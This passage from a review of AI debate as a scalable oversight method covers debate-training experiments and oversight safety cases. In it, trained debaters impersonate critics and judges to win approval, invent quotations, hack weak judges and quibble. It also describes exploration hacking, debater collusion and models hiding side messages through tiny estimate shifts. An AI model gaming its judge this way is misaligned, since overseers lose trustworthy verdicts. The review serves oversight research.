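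Debate tended to help when it supplied something the judge lacked and could use. In the study by Khan and colleagues this was a passage from a story, and in the study by Elasky and colleagues it was often a counterexample. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the human participants improved and most of the models didn't, which may be because the models already had facts that the humans lacked.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not too much more. They think small open models were too weak to evaluate the arguments, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them. This doesn't fit their results for people very well, since they presume the gap was widest between the debaters and people, yet people clearly gained. The gap may matter less than whether the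 judge can follow the particular argument.

The two recent studies of human judges also give different impressions. In the detective debates, participants were right only about half the time overall. But these were hard cases, because each debate set the culprit against the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Most of the debates also contained a manipulation on one side or the other.

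All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the judge could not be scored without them. A computer could test the programs, and the detective stories came with solutions. Debate is meant for questions that the overseer cannot settle in these ways. If the decline that Engels and colleagues observed continues, judges will do worse on those questions than the experiments suggest.

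### Mistakes the judge repeats

Asking a judge again, or asking several people, cancels out most random mistakes, but systematic mistakes come up every time. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards these systematic mistakes. This is a form of judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Suppose the traveller greatly overestimates the danger of long flights. Alice can then win for Alaska, using only true facts, by turning the debate to the length of the flight to Bali.

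UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a change to the formal protocols that would reduce this problem. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction *ε* (epsilon) of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Before they argue, Bob may mark up to a fraction *ε* of the questions that the judge might have to answer. He can then replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any answer he likes.

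For example, if there are 10,000 possible questions and *ε* is 1 per cent, Bob can mark 100 of them. If Alice still wins, her case does not depend on the judge being right about any particular 100 questions, so the judge's unknown mistakes cannot have produced the verdict. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument this robust.

Like the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate, this rule rejects some true claims. If Alice's case depends on 60 questions, Bob can mark them all and defeat her, even if the judge would have answered every one correctly. A reader made the same objection, noting that the questions relevant to any one claim are usually a tiny fraction of all possible questions.

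The rule also depends on what "all possible questions" means. If *ε* refers to the questions people ordinarily face, debaters could move to strange questions that people rarely meet and mostly get wrong, all of which might fit within the 1 per cent. If *ε* refers to the questions that come up in debates, researchers can at least see them, but still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

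Bob's list of marked questions could be far too long to write down. UK AISI therefore proposes making a frozen copy of Bob, named Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it arises. Asking Cliff about a random sample of questions would show whether he marks too many. Choosing well would require Cliff to foresee much of the debate, and the proposal leaves open how he could.

Another reader asked how to measure *ε* when hard questions have no answer key. One reply was to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions and use their answers as a standard. Another was to raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. This second method would set *ε* near the highest value that still allows useful work, but people may make mistakes more often than that.

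### Juries

Voudouris proposes having a jury of people judge each debate. This helps if the jurors make different mistakes, but it can make matters worse if they share a bias. Suppose each juror has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A three-person jury deciding by majority will be wrong 21.6 per cent of the time, and a seven-person jury only 12.6 per cent. Now suppose a debater finds an argument that misleads 60 per cent of people. The three-person jury will be wrong 64.8 per cent of the time, and the seven-person jury 71 per cent.

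Carro and colleagues tested juries by combining the verdicts of people who had read a debate. Weighting each vote by the juror's stated confidence gave the study's best result for people, with accuracy rising from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. With ordinary voting, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Both rises started from below 50 per cent, as in the basic experiment, so their size needs the same caution. Discussion among jurors did not help, as people were right 63.0 per cent of the time before talking the debate over and 62.2 per cent after.

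Juries of models showed no significant gain in most set-ups, and seven judges did no better than three. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion mostly made them conform. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

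Carro and colleagues suggest this could challenge Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is weak evidence against that claim because the jurors had no reward for exposing one another's errors, and their false beliefs came from their instructions.

Panels that mixed different models did better. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, and judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. However, the judges in mixed panels also had different personas, with details such as age or background, so the study can't show which kind of variety helped. It also didn't test voting in mixed panels, although voting worked best for people.

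These juries had an easier task than they would have in training. The debaters argued for fixed statements and did not know what the jurors believed. A debater in training would learn from each verdict and could discover which mistakes the jurors share.

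## What training by debate teaches

Most of the debaters in those experiments were not rewarded for winning. Debate training rewards any speech that wins, whether it exposes an error or only impresses the judge. A judge who does well on today's debates may therefore do badly once debaters are trained to win. To find out what debaters learn, researchers have to train them and watch how their answers and arguments change.

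### A first success, with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Copies of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, debated questions about the QuALITY stories, each arguing for an assigned answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted from the stories.

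For each debate, the model wrote alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate to its end from each speech to estimate how confident the judge would be in that side. They then trained the model, without an answer key, to favor the more convincing speech. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the model was trained this way. When the researchers instead trained consultants to persuade the same judge, the judge's accuracy did not improve as the consultants became more persuasive.

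The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. In one comparison, the judge read two consultants' cases side by side, but neither consultant saw the other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides. A transcript from the study suggests why the replies added little. The debaters disagree about whether a family in a story is travelling to colonise planets or to make money. In their second speeches, they use almost identical sentences to accuse each other of misinterpreting a character's words. A judge who has not read the story has little basis for deciding which accusation is fair.

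Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so the training taught the model to argue well for whichever answer it received. Judges learned more from better advocates, but the experiment could not show whether training made the model's own answers more truthful.

### Letting Alice choose her answer

The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind could show this because Alice writes her own solution. She works on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Bob reads her solution and writes a short critique. Both can reason privately before writing. The judge then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

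A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which can solve about 67 per cent of the problems on its own. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. This setup imitates a company that uses its previous model to supervise the training of the next.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In the first, the baseline, she has no opponent and the judge reads only her solution. In the second, a program checks her answer against an answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

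| Training method | What decides Alice's reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | A judge who reads her solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | A judge who reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | A match with the correct answer | 77.3% |

In the first two methods the answer key served only to measure the results. It let the researchers detect reward hacking by comparing the judge's verdicts with the truth. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

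MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge approves, and *FN* and *TN* are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that it rejects.

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. Alice then learns to sound more convincing. She still gets 70 answers right, but the judge now approves 68 of those and 25 of the wrong ones. Her approval rate has risen from 75 to 93 per cent, while the MCC has fallen to 0.25. The judge's accuracy has fallen only from 85 to 73 per cent, which understates the damage, since a judge that approved every answer would score 70 per cent.

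Roughly speaking, when Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then declined as the judge's MCC fell. With Bob as her opponent, the MCC held steady for much longer and her accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that is safe to run for too long is more useful than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

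Debate raised peak accuracy by about two points, or 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training with the answer key. This result comes from four debate runs, three baseline runs and a single run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too confident because their analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

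Slower training may also partly explain why Alice's accuracy stayed stable. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so each step put less pressure on her to exploit the judge. However, matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both had roughly stopped improving by 40 per cent of the way through training, and Alice's accuracy did not fall afterwards.

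Other changes that might have helped the judge did not. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, hacking came sooner. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Early trials that allowed draws, or used a critic that did not learn, did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. They also cite contrary evidence from Gould and colleagues, who selected the best of several outputs instead of training the models, and found that adding a critic helped but optimising it added little.

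### What Alice and Bob learned to write

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert remarks into her solutions, written as if by him or the judge, saying that the solution was sound. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such remarks by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

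In one problem, a boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top of a pile. By lunch the secretary has typed the eighth. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice assumes that the ninth letter arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first, which gives 128 orders. She then has an imaginary Bob report that he can't find flaws, and an imaginary judge call the logic clean. The real judge repeats her reasoning and approves it. A real opponent would have had every reason to point out that the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or may receive it after typing some of the others, and that the right answer is 704.

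With a real Bob, Alice stopped impersonating people, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or not justified, and the judge found this convincing. In one case, Alice was looking for the smallest value of an expression and used a number that the problem's conditions ruled out. Bob identified the error in a few sentences, and the judge checked his point with its own algebra and rejected her answer.

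He also learned to quibble. When Alice correctly solves a problem about a geometric sequence, she says her formula assumes the first term is not zero and that she will treat zero separately, which she does. Bob tells the judge that this contradicts her own method and that she hasn't proved her answers are the only ones. Anyone who had tried to follow her would have seen no contradiction. The judge works through the algebra and rules for Alice, so the bluff fails, but other quibbles, such as whether the numbers in a problem could be complex, sometimes won Bob a few of the eight votes.

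These habits developed despite Bob's instructions. One version of his prompt called him an honest broker and told him to confirm correct solutions. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, and he behaved alike under both prompts. The obligation to confirm correct solutions appeared only in the prompt, and a reward for doing the opposite overrode it. Bob moved from examining Alice's solution towards eristic dialogue, in which the aim is to win.

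The same pressure can favour honesty. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give a wrong answer and deceive the judge. At first she obeyed, once writing that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. During training she stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, because correct solutions won more often. Her peak accuracy was close to that of an Alice given ordinary instructions. This is a mild test of misalignment, since a model told to lie has less reason to keep lying than one that has learned to lie.

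A weaker judge led to more bluffing. In these runs the judge could not reason before deciding and had fewer than fifty words for its response. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, often in bold type and capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the verdicts were more reliable and her accuracy came close to what she reached in a two-turn debate before the stronger judge. But the extra turn made neither debater fairer, and Alice replied in the same style as Bob, with capitals and accusations against him.

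Even with the stronger judge, the results depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. In a post about the experiments, the team says Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. A word limit is crude because it also stops Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

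A further experiment suggests that it is hard to convince this judge of the truth. The researchers trained Bob against a fixed Alice, using the answer key. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have responded too erratically for Bob to learn how to persuade it, or it may have changed its initial verdict too rarely.

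### Whether Bob's dishonesty matters

The post defends a protocol in which Bob may lie. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues mostly do not mind what Bob does as long as it makes that answer correct. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can whether or not the client is guilty. They intend Bob's attacks to force Alice to write a solution that nobody can easily discredit.

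This defence would be stronger if Bob were a separate model. In these experiments the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both players, so the model that answers users has also practised bluffing a judge. Kenton and colleagues want to use debate mainly because they worry that a model rewarded for cheating on its tasks may become more willing to cheat in general. Debate is meant to prevent those mistaken rewards, but a successful bluff earns one too. Their experiments measured mathematical accuracy and the judge's reliability, so they don't show whether what the model learns as Bob affects its behaviour elsewhere. Separate weights would avoid some of the risk but would double the memory needed for training.

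### A second experiment, with a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, Wells's team also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge and compared debate with a lone solver and with an answer key. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and this reward hacking worsened during training.

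A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on which answers are rewarded more. Suppose a misleading critic persuades the judge to reject 70 per cent of correct answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones. A correct answer still wins three times as often as a wrong one, so the solver can still learn mathematics. The solver's accuracy alone is therefore a poor sign that the debate is honest.

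Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. The model Wells and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of their problems and judge most of the solutions. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Gemini had more room to improve at both solving and criticising.

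This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments also differed in their models, judges, data and training methods. The word limit may matter as much. Without it, Bob exploited the judge in the Google DeepMind experiments too, which suggests both teams met the same problem and one contained it. Running both sets of problems with and without the limit would help separate the explanations. Carro and colleagues reviewed both experiments in October 2026 and still describe preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

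### From winning debates to being safe

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would need more than a rising accuracy curve. Buhl and colleagues set out what else in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for about twelve hours, sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The case makes four claims:

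1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low after deployment.
4. In this setting, the few remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim means that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. Kenton's matches between earlier and later players offer some support, since neither side was still clearly improving and the players did not cycle through the same strategies. But players can stop improving before they have found the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, both debaters might avoid a good counterargument that they don't want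 people to know about. The debate would still look hard-fought to the judge, who would not learn about the missing counterargument.

The case therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to obtain them. One idea is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If he soon finds ways to beat her, one of them was probably holding back. Kenton's team did train Bob against a fixed Alice, but they used an answer key and were studying his abilities, so the result does not settle this. The runs in which Alice disobeyed her instruction to deceive do not settle it either, because she freely tried the correct answers that training then rewarded. Kenton and colleagues concede that debaters who are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, and they rely on starting with models that are not misaligned.

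The second claim links winning debates to honesty, which Buhl and colleagues define as giving correct answers. Since people can't check the answers directly, the argument relies on an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every line of debate. Buhl and colleagues assume that this procedure, though far too large to run, would reach the truth. The developer then has to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and that those answers remain true even with small disturbances.

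A proof could support the first half, and the protocol they have in mind is prover-estimator debate. The second half depends on people and language. Some truths may be hard to put into an explicit argument, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising. A debater might also change a word's meaning between subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the change. Judges may share biases too.

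Kenton's results support a weaker version of this claim, that debate can reward correct answers reliably enough to improve them. In the model of Lechner and colleagues, a few wrong verdicts can do disproportionate damage to learning. Alice improved even though her judge made many mistakes, so this worst case is not inevitable. The experiments provide little evidence about the full argument, because Bob criticised a whole solution in one speech and nobody divided it into subclaims for further debate. A flaw in Alice's reasoning also did not prove her answer wrong, so the judge might still have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

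Even at her best, Alice got about a quarter of her answers wrong. Training with the answer key left nearly as many errors, so most of hers probably reflect the difficulty of the problems. But a safety case that equates honesty with correctness has to count them all as dishonest. It also requires a game in which both debaters do best by being honest, and Bob's bluffs show that this game did not meet that condition. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their study as the first to train language-model agents on prover-estimator debate from start to finish. They too used tasks with checkable answers, which many of the research questions in the safety case lack.

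The third claim relies on continuing to train the agent after deployment. The developers would use debates to assess its answers and actions, and would retrain it at regular intervals with the same reward. A separate copy, trained as a checker, would also debate the finished paper several times, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed every time. Kenton's finding that accuracy held up over many training steps is encouraging, because if training made the judge less accurate, the agent would get worse the longer training ran. However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The experiments did not examine new kinds of work, or a model that behaves well in training but differently when it believes nobody is checking.

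The fourth claim is about the setting, so training results can't establish it. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1 per cent are bad, that makes about ten bad actions, which is tolerable if sabotage would need at least fifty. But an error rate is an average, and an agent could behave perfectly in most runs and take all its bad actions in one. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to plan across runs, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

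In 2025, they did not think existing techniques were enough to make a strong safety argument this way. Training experiments since then have strengthened parts of the second and third claims, though only for mathematics, and have not provided the missing exploration guarantees.

### Use at the frontier laboratories

No frontier laboratory is publicly known to use debate in production. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reports "no documented case" of these laboratories using such scalable oversight protocols in production. Some could be using them without saying so, since companies do not disclose everything about how they train their models. Google DeepMind's team presented its work in August 2026 as continuing research, with plans to extend debate to tasks without clear right answers and to reduce the judge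 hacking in later turns.

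## Whether it pays to state the opponent's case fairly

In the Google DeepMind experiments, Bob quibbled and invented quotations because these tactics fooled some judges. A debater trained this way will state its opponent's case fairly only if doing so wins debates at least as often as misrepresenting it. Whether it does depends mainly on how often the opponent corrects a misrepresentation and the judge believes the correction.

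### When a straw man pays

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Bob wins 60 per cent of debates when he states Alice's argument fairly. With a straw man, he wins 80 per cent if nobody corrects it, but only 40 per cent if Alice corrects it and the judge credits her correction. If *c* is the chance of a credited correction, his chance of winning with a straw man is:

0.8 × (1 − *c*) + 0.4 × *c* = 0.8 − 0.4*c*

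This is below 0.6 only when *c* is more than one half. Bob does better by misrepresenting Alice when *c* is lower, so Scriven's argument that charity is prudent holds only above that threshold.

For a correction to be credited, Alice must notice the straw man, have a turn to answer it, and convince the judge. If she answers 70 per cent of straw men and the judge credits 70 per cent of her answers, *c* is 0.49 and a straw man still slightly raises Bob's chance of winning. If both figures are 80 per cent, *c* is 0.64 and Bob wins only 54.4 per cent of the time with a straw man, so he should be fair. In the last speech of a debate, *c* is zero because Alice can't reply, so a straw man always raises Bob's chance of winning.

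The designer could tell the judge to punish exposed straw men more severely. If Bob then won 20 per cent of the debates in which Alice corrected him, the threshold would fall to one third. But Alice would also gain more from false accusations. Suppose that in one debate out of five she convinces the judge that Bob's fair statement was a straw man, and he suffers the same penalty. Bob now wins 52 per cent of debates by being fair instead of 60, and the threshold rises to about 47 per cent. Judges will probably have to deal with such accusations, since both debaters in the transcript from Arnesen and colleagues accused each other of misinterpretation in almost identical words.

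None of the experiments described so far measured *c*. Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged in the debates that contained straw men, so the straw men went uncorrected. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from Alice made a weak judge's verdicts more reliable, but they did not count how often she corrected a misreading. To estimate *c*, researchers could take finished debates, replace one fair statement with a straw man, let the debaters continue from there, and count the corrections that change the judge's mind.

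### What it costs to help the opponent

Steelmanning can hurt Bob in a different way, because it gives Alice arguments she might have missed. Suppose Bob wins 60 per cent of the time if the argument about late passports never comes up, and 45 per cent if it does. Alice will think of it herself with probability *r*. If Bob raises it, his win rate falls by 15 percentage points in the debates where she would have missed it and stays the same in the others, so the average drop is 15 × (1 − *r*) points. That is 1.5 points against a copy of himself that finds the argument nine times in ten, and 10.5 points against a weaker opponent that finds it three times in ten.

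Bob could make up for what he loses by steelmanning if judges think better of a debater who raises and answers an objection before the opponent can raise it. If this lifts his win rate from 45 to 50 per cent, steelmanning is worthwhile whenever *r* is more than two thirds. It is unknown whether judges in AI debate give this kind of credit, as none of the studies described here tested it.

Bob has the least incentive to be fair when the traveller most needs him to be, which is when Alice would have missed an argument for her own side. The traveller can then learn of it only from Bob, who has the most to lose by raising it. If Alice would have raised the argument anyway, Bob loses little by stating it, but he also tells the traveller little.

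### What accurate statements can still convey

A debater can be accurate about both the facts and its opponent and still use the debate for a purpose of its own. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater, Alice, could prove it with many different pieces of true evidence. She picks the ones that suggest the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about the cause that nobody asked for or tested.

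Competition does little to prevent this. Bob earns his reward by changing the verdict on safety, so he gains nothing by challenging a side message that doesn't affect the verdict.

An appendix gives a simple case in which every possible answer is true. A program must name any marked entry in a long list. Three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, but the observer doesn't know which. If the program tries entries at random until it finds a marked one, its answer comes from the fuller half 75 per cent of the time, which gives the observer a clue. A program that already knows which half is fuller can strengthen the clue. If it makes 70 per cent of its tries in that half instead of 50, its answers are all still correct, but 87.5 per cent of them come from there.

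The main theorems use the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Alice estimates a probability at each step and Bob can stop the debate if an estimate is too far off. Alice knows some fact that has nothing to do with the verdict. She raises every estimate slightly if the fact is true and lowers them all slightly if it is false. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, so she wins about as often as before.

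The shifts add up over many steps. Holland and colleagues prove that the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps, until the judge could work out the fact. However, with the protocol's printed constants, a shift must be smaller than about 0.04 percentage points to be safe for Alice. At that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the hint would be very faint in a short debate.

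Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average of Alice's errors over a window of recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average, which makes a persistent shift easier to detect. A window of 100 steps can expose shifts about a tenth the size of those that a check on one step can expose. The judge must do more work because she has to check the whole window.

This remedy works because each estimate has a correct value to compare it with. There is no such standard for which true facts about a bridge Alice should mention, or which of her sentences Bob should quote. He could quote her accurately and still choose only the passages that make her look careless. Holland and colleagues did not test any models, but they cite 2026 work by Hu and colleagues as showing that language models can manipulate beliefs without making directly false claims.

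### How models treat their opponents now

Models not trained to win debates also have habits in dealing with opponents. For *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) collected 97 exchanges from American presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character. Five models then replied in place of the attacked candidate, either as a generic debater or in that candidate's persona.

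| Reply to the attack | Politicians | Models as generic debaters | Models in persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute the accusation | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| Deny that it supports the conclusion | 9% | 18% | 7% |
| Attack the opponent's character in return | 32% | 15% | 17% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-4.1 mini attacked in return no more than 3 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3.0 Pro did so about a quarter of the time. The classification is also open to question because two of the three annotators, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, were among the models tested.

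Gajewska and colleagues regard the models' restraint as a weakness, because a candidate's character matters to voters and attacking it can be a legitimate move. They think safety training suppresses such attacks. In AI debate the restraint is welcome, since Alice's character doesn't affect whether Bali is the better choice. But when the models did attack in return, they were often abusive. The models also had nothing to gain by winning. Training could easily remove their restraint, since the debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained before a weak judge ended up accusing each other in capital letters.

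A debater that expects to win has little reason to concede anything. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 policy debates among ten models, which privately rated their chances of winning after each of their three speeches. The average rating rose from 72.9 per cent to 83.3 per cent. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides finished by rating their own chances at 75 per cent or higher, though only one could win. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50 per cent, their average rating rose from 50.0 to 57.1 per cent.

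Each model gave its rating before it saw the opponent's speech for that round, which may explain part of the increase. People have a similar bias. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average. The bias probably matters less for models trained to debate. Training rewards whatever wins, so a model can learn when conceding helps even if it always expects to win.

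Bob may also misrepresent Alice because he has misunderstood her, and then a reward for fairness won't help until he understands her better. De Wynter and Yuan (2025, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*) collected 51 debates, most between a person and a language model, to find out how well models follow an argument. Professional annotators and four other models then assessed the arguments and named a winner. The models' agreement with the annotators was often close to chance. On average, the models named the speaker they had scored higher as the winner only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the annotators.

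De Wynter and Yuan conclude from these results that models can debate convincingly without understanding what they are talking about. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because the models that assessed the debates had not taken part in them. GPT-4o also agreed with the annotators reasonably well on whether a speaker's reasons were relevant and consistent. All the models are now old, so the result gives more reason to test newer debaters' understanding than to conclude that they lack it.

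### Quoting and restating

A designer could require Bob to quote Alice before attacking her, and have software confirm that the words are hers. Khan and colleagues tested a related rule in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Software marked every quotation that exactly matched the hidden story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. When the debaters had to argue without quotations, a model judge became less accurate, because the debater with the false answer could lie more easily. The judge did best when the debaters could present only quotations and no arguments. Model judges sometimes believed quotations that had failed the check.

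This is only indirect evidence about straw men, because the software checked quotations against the story, not against the opponent's speeches. Checking quotations against the debate transcript would be easy, and it would catch those that Bob invented in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. It would not catch a weak man, or an accurate quotation followed by a misleading interpretation. Prasad and Nguyen required debaters to quote the exact claim they were answering, and say that this prevents misrepresentation, but they did not compare debates with and without the rule.

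A stricter rule would make Bob restate Alice's point and let him attack it only after she accepts his version. She could then correct a straw man before he builds on it. But she could also stall by rejecting every version, or use her corrections to retreat to a safer claim. The designer could limit her to one correction, after which Bob must answer her own wording. Each disputed point would then add at least two speeches for the judge to read.

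No study described here tested a restatement that the opponent had to approve. One debater in de Wynter and Yuan's study did something similar in private, writing down what it took the other side's position to be before it replied. People rated their satisfaction with these debates at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for debates against ordinary ChatGPT. But this debater also followed a formal set of dialogue rules, so restating may not have contributed to the difference.

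### Unanswered points and concessions

Treating an unanswered point as conceded, as competitive debating does, would stop Bob from refuting only Alice's weakest argument. It would also reward her for making more arguments than he can answer. If a claim takes 20 words and a refutation 60, a 150-word speech has room for seven claims but only two refutations, so Alice would win five points by default. The designer could prevent this by having her name the one or two points on which her answer depends and applying the rule only to those. Prasad and Nguyen's AI judges kept track of unanswered points, but again there was no comparison to show whether this made the debates fairer.

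Researchers have mostly treated concessions as a problem. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a false answer, which they called a self-defeating bias, and rewrote their prompts to reduce it. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to reasoning that fitted its assigned side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on a shared position. Both decisions are reasonable if the experiment needs someone to defend each answer, but they also discourage the admissions that a fairness rule would reward.

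Suppose that conceding a good point lowers Bob's chance of winning from 60 to 50 per cent. To encourage him to concede, a bonus would have to outweigh that loss of 10 percentage points. Bob could earn the bonus with less harm to his chances by conceding something trivial, such as that Alaska is cold in winter, so the judge would need to know which concessions matter. None of the experiments described here offered such a bonus. In early trials, de Wynter and Yuan found that their rules didn't allow enough for concessions, and that the debater sometimes challenged every statement the other person made. They added rules for concessions and limited the number of questions. Rules can therefore change how a model argues when it has not been trained to win debates, though such training may undo the change.

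### Freedom to agree

If debaters are free to agree, neither has to attack an argument it thinks is right. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, a critic with this freedom helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also let debaters agree. Two models start with different answers to an expert-level question. In each round they look for the premise or step they disagree on, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. When they agree or run out of rounds, a weaker judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer. The judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent when both models had to defend their first answers.

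The models have the same goal, so neither gains by misrepresenting the other. But the judge nearly always accepts an answer that both models give, so the result depends mainly on whether they agree on the right one. Suppose they agree on the right answer in 55 per cent of cases and on a wrong one in 30 per cent, and the judge guesses between their two answers in the remaining 15 per cent. She will be right 62.5 per cent of the time without catching any mistakes.

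Jiang and colleagues assume that the models mostly follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be just as dangerous in a debate. That claim is doubtful, at least in theory, because the debate theorems allow for one dishonest debater as long as the other plays correctly. A model that may adopt its opponent's answer can be persuaded to abandon a correct one, leaving nobody to defend it to the judge.

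### Cross-examining the debaters

Alice could also expose a straw man by asking Bob where she made the claim he attributes to her. He would have to quote her or withdraw the attribution. Leaving the questions to the judge may not be enough. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript, and model judges became less accurate when a model asked questions during the debate.

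Cross-examining separate copies suggests a further test. The developer could show a fresh copy of Bob only Alice's speech and ask it for a neutral summary. If the summary is accurate but Bob's version in the debate is not, the judge has evidence that Bob understood Alice and misrepresented her. This takes only one more query to the model. However, the copy has the same training as Bob, so it might guess why it is being asked and distort her argument in the same way. If both have misunderstood her, the two versions will match and the test will not reveal the mistake. The theorems about cross-examination deal with explicit computations, not paraphrases, and none of the experiments described here tried it for this purpose.

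### What an advocate owes the court

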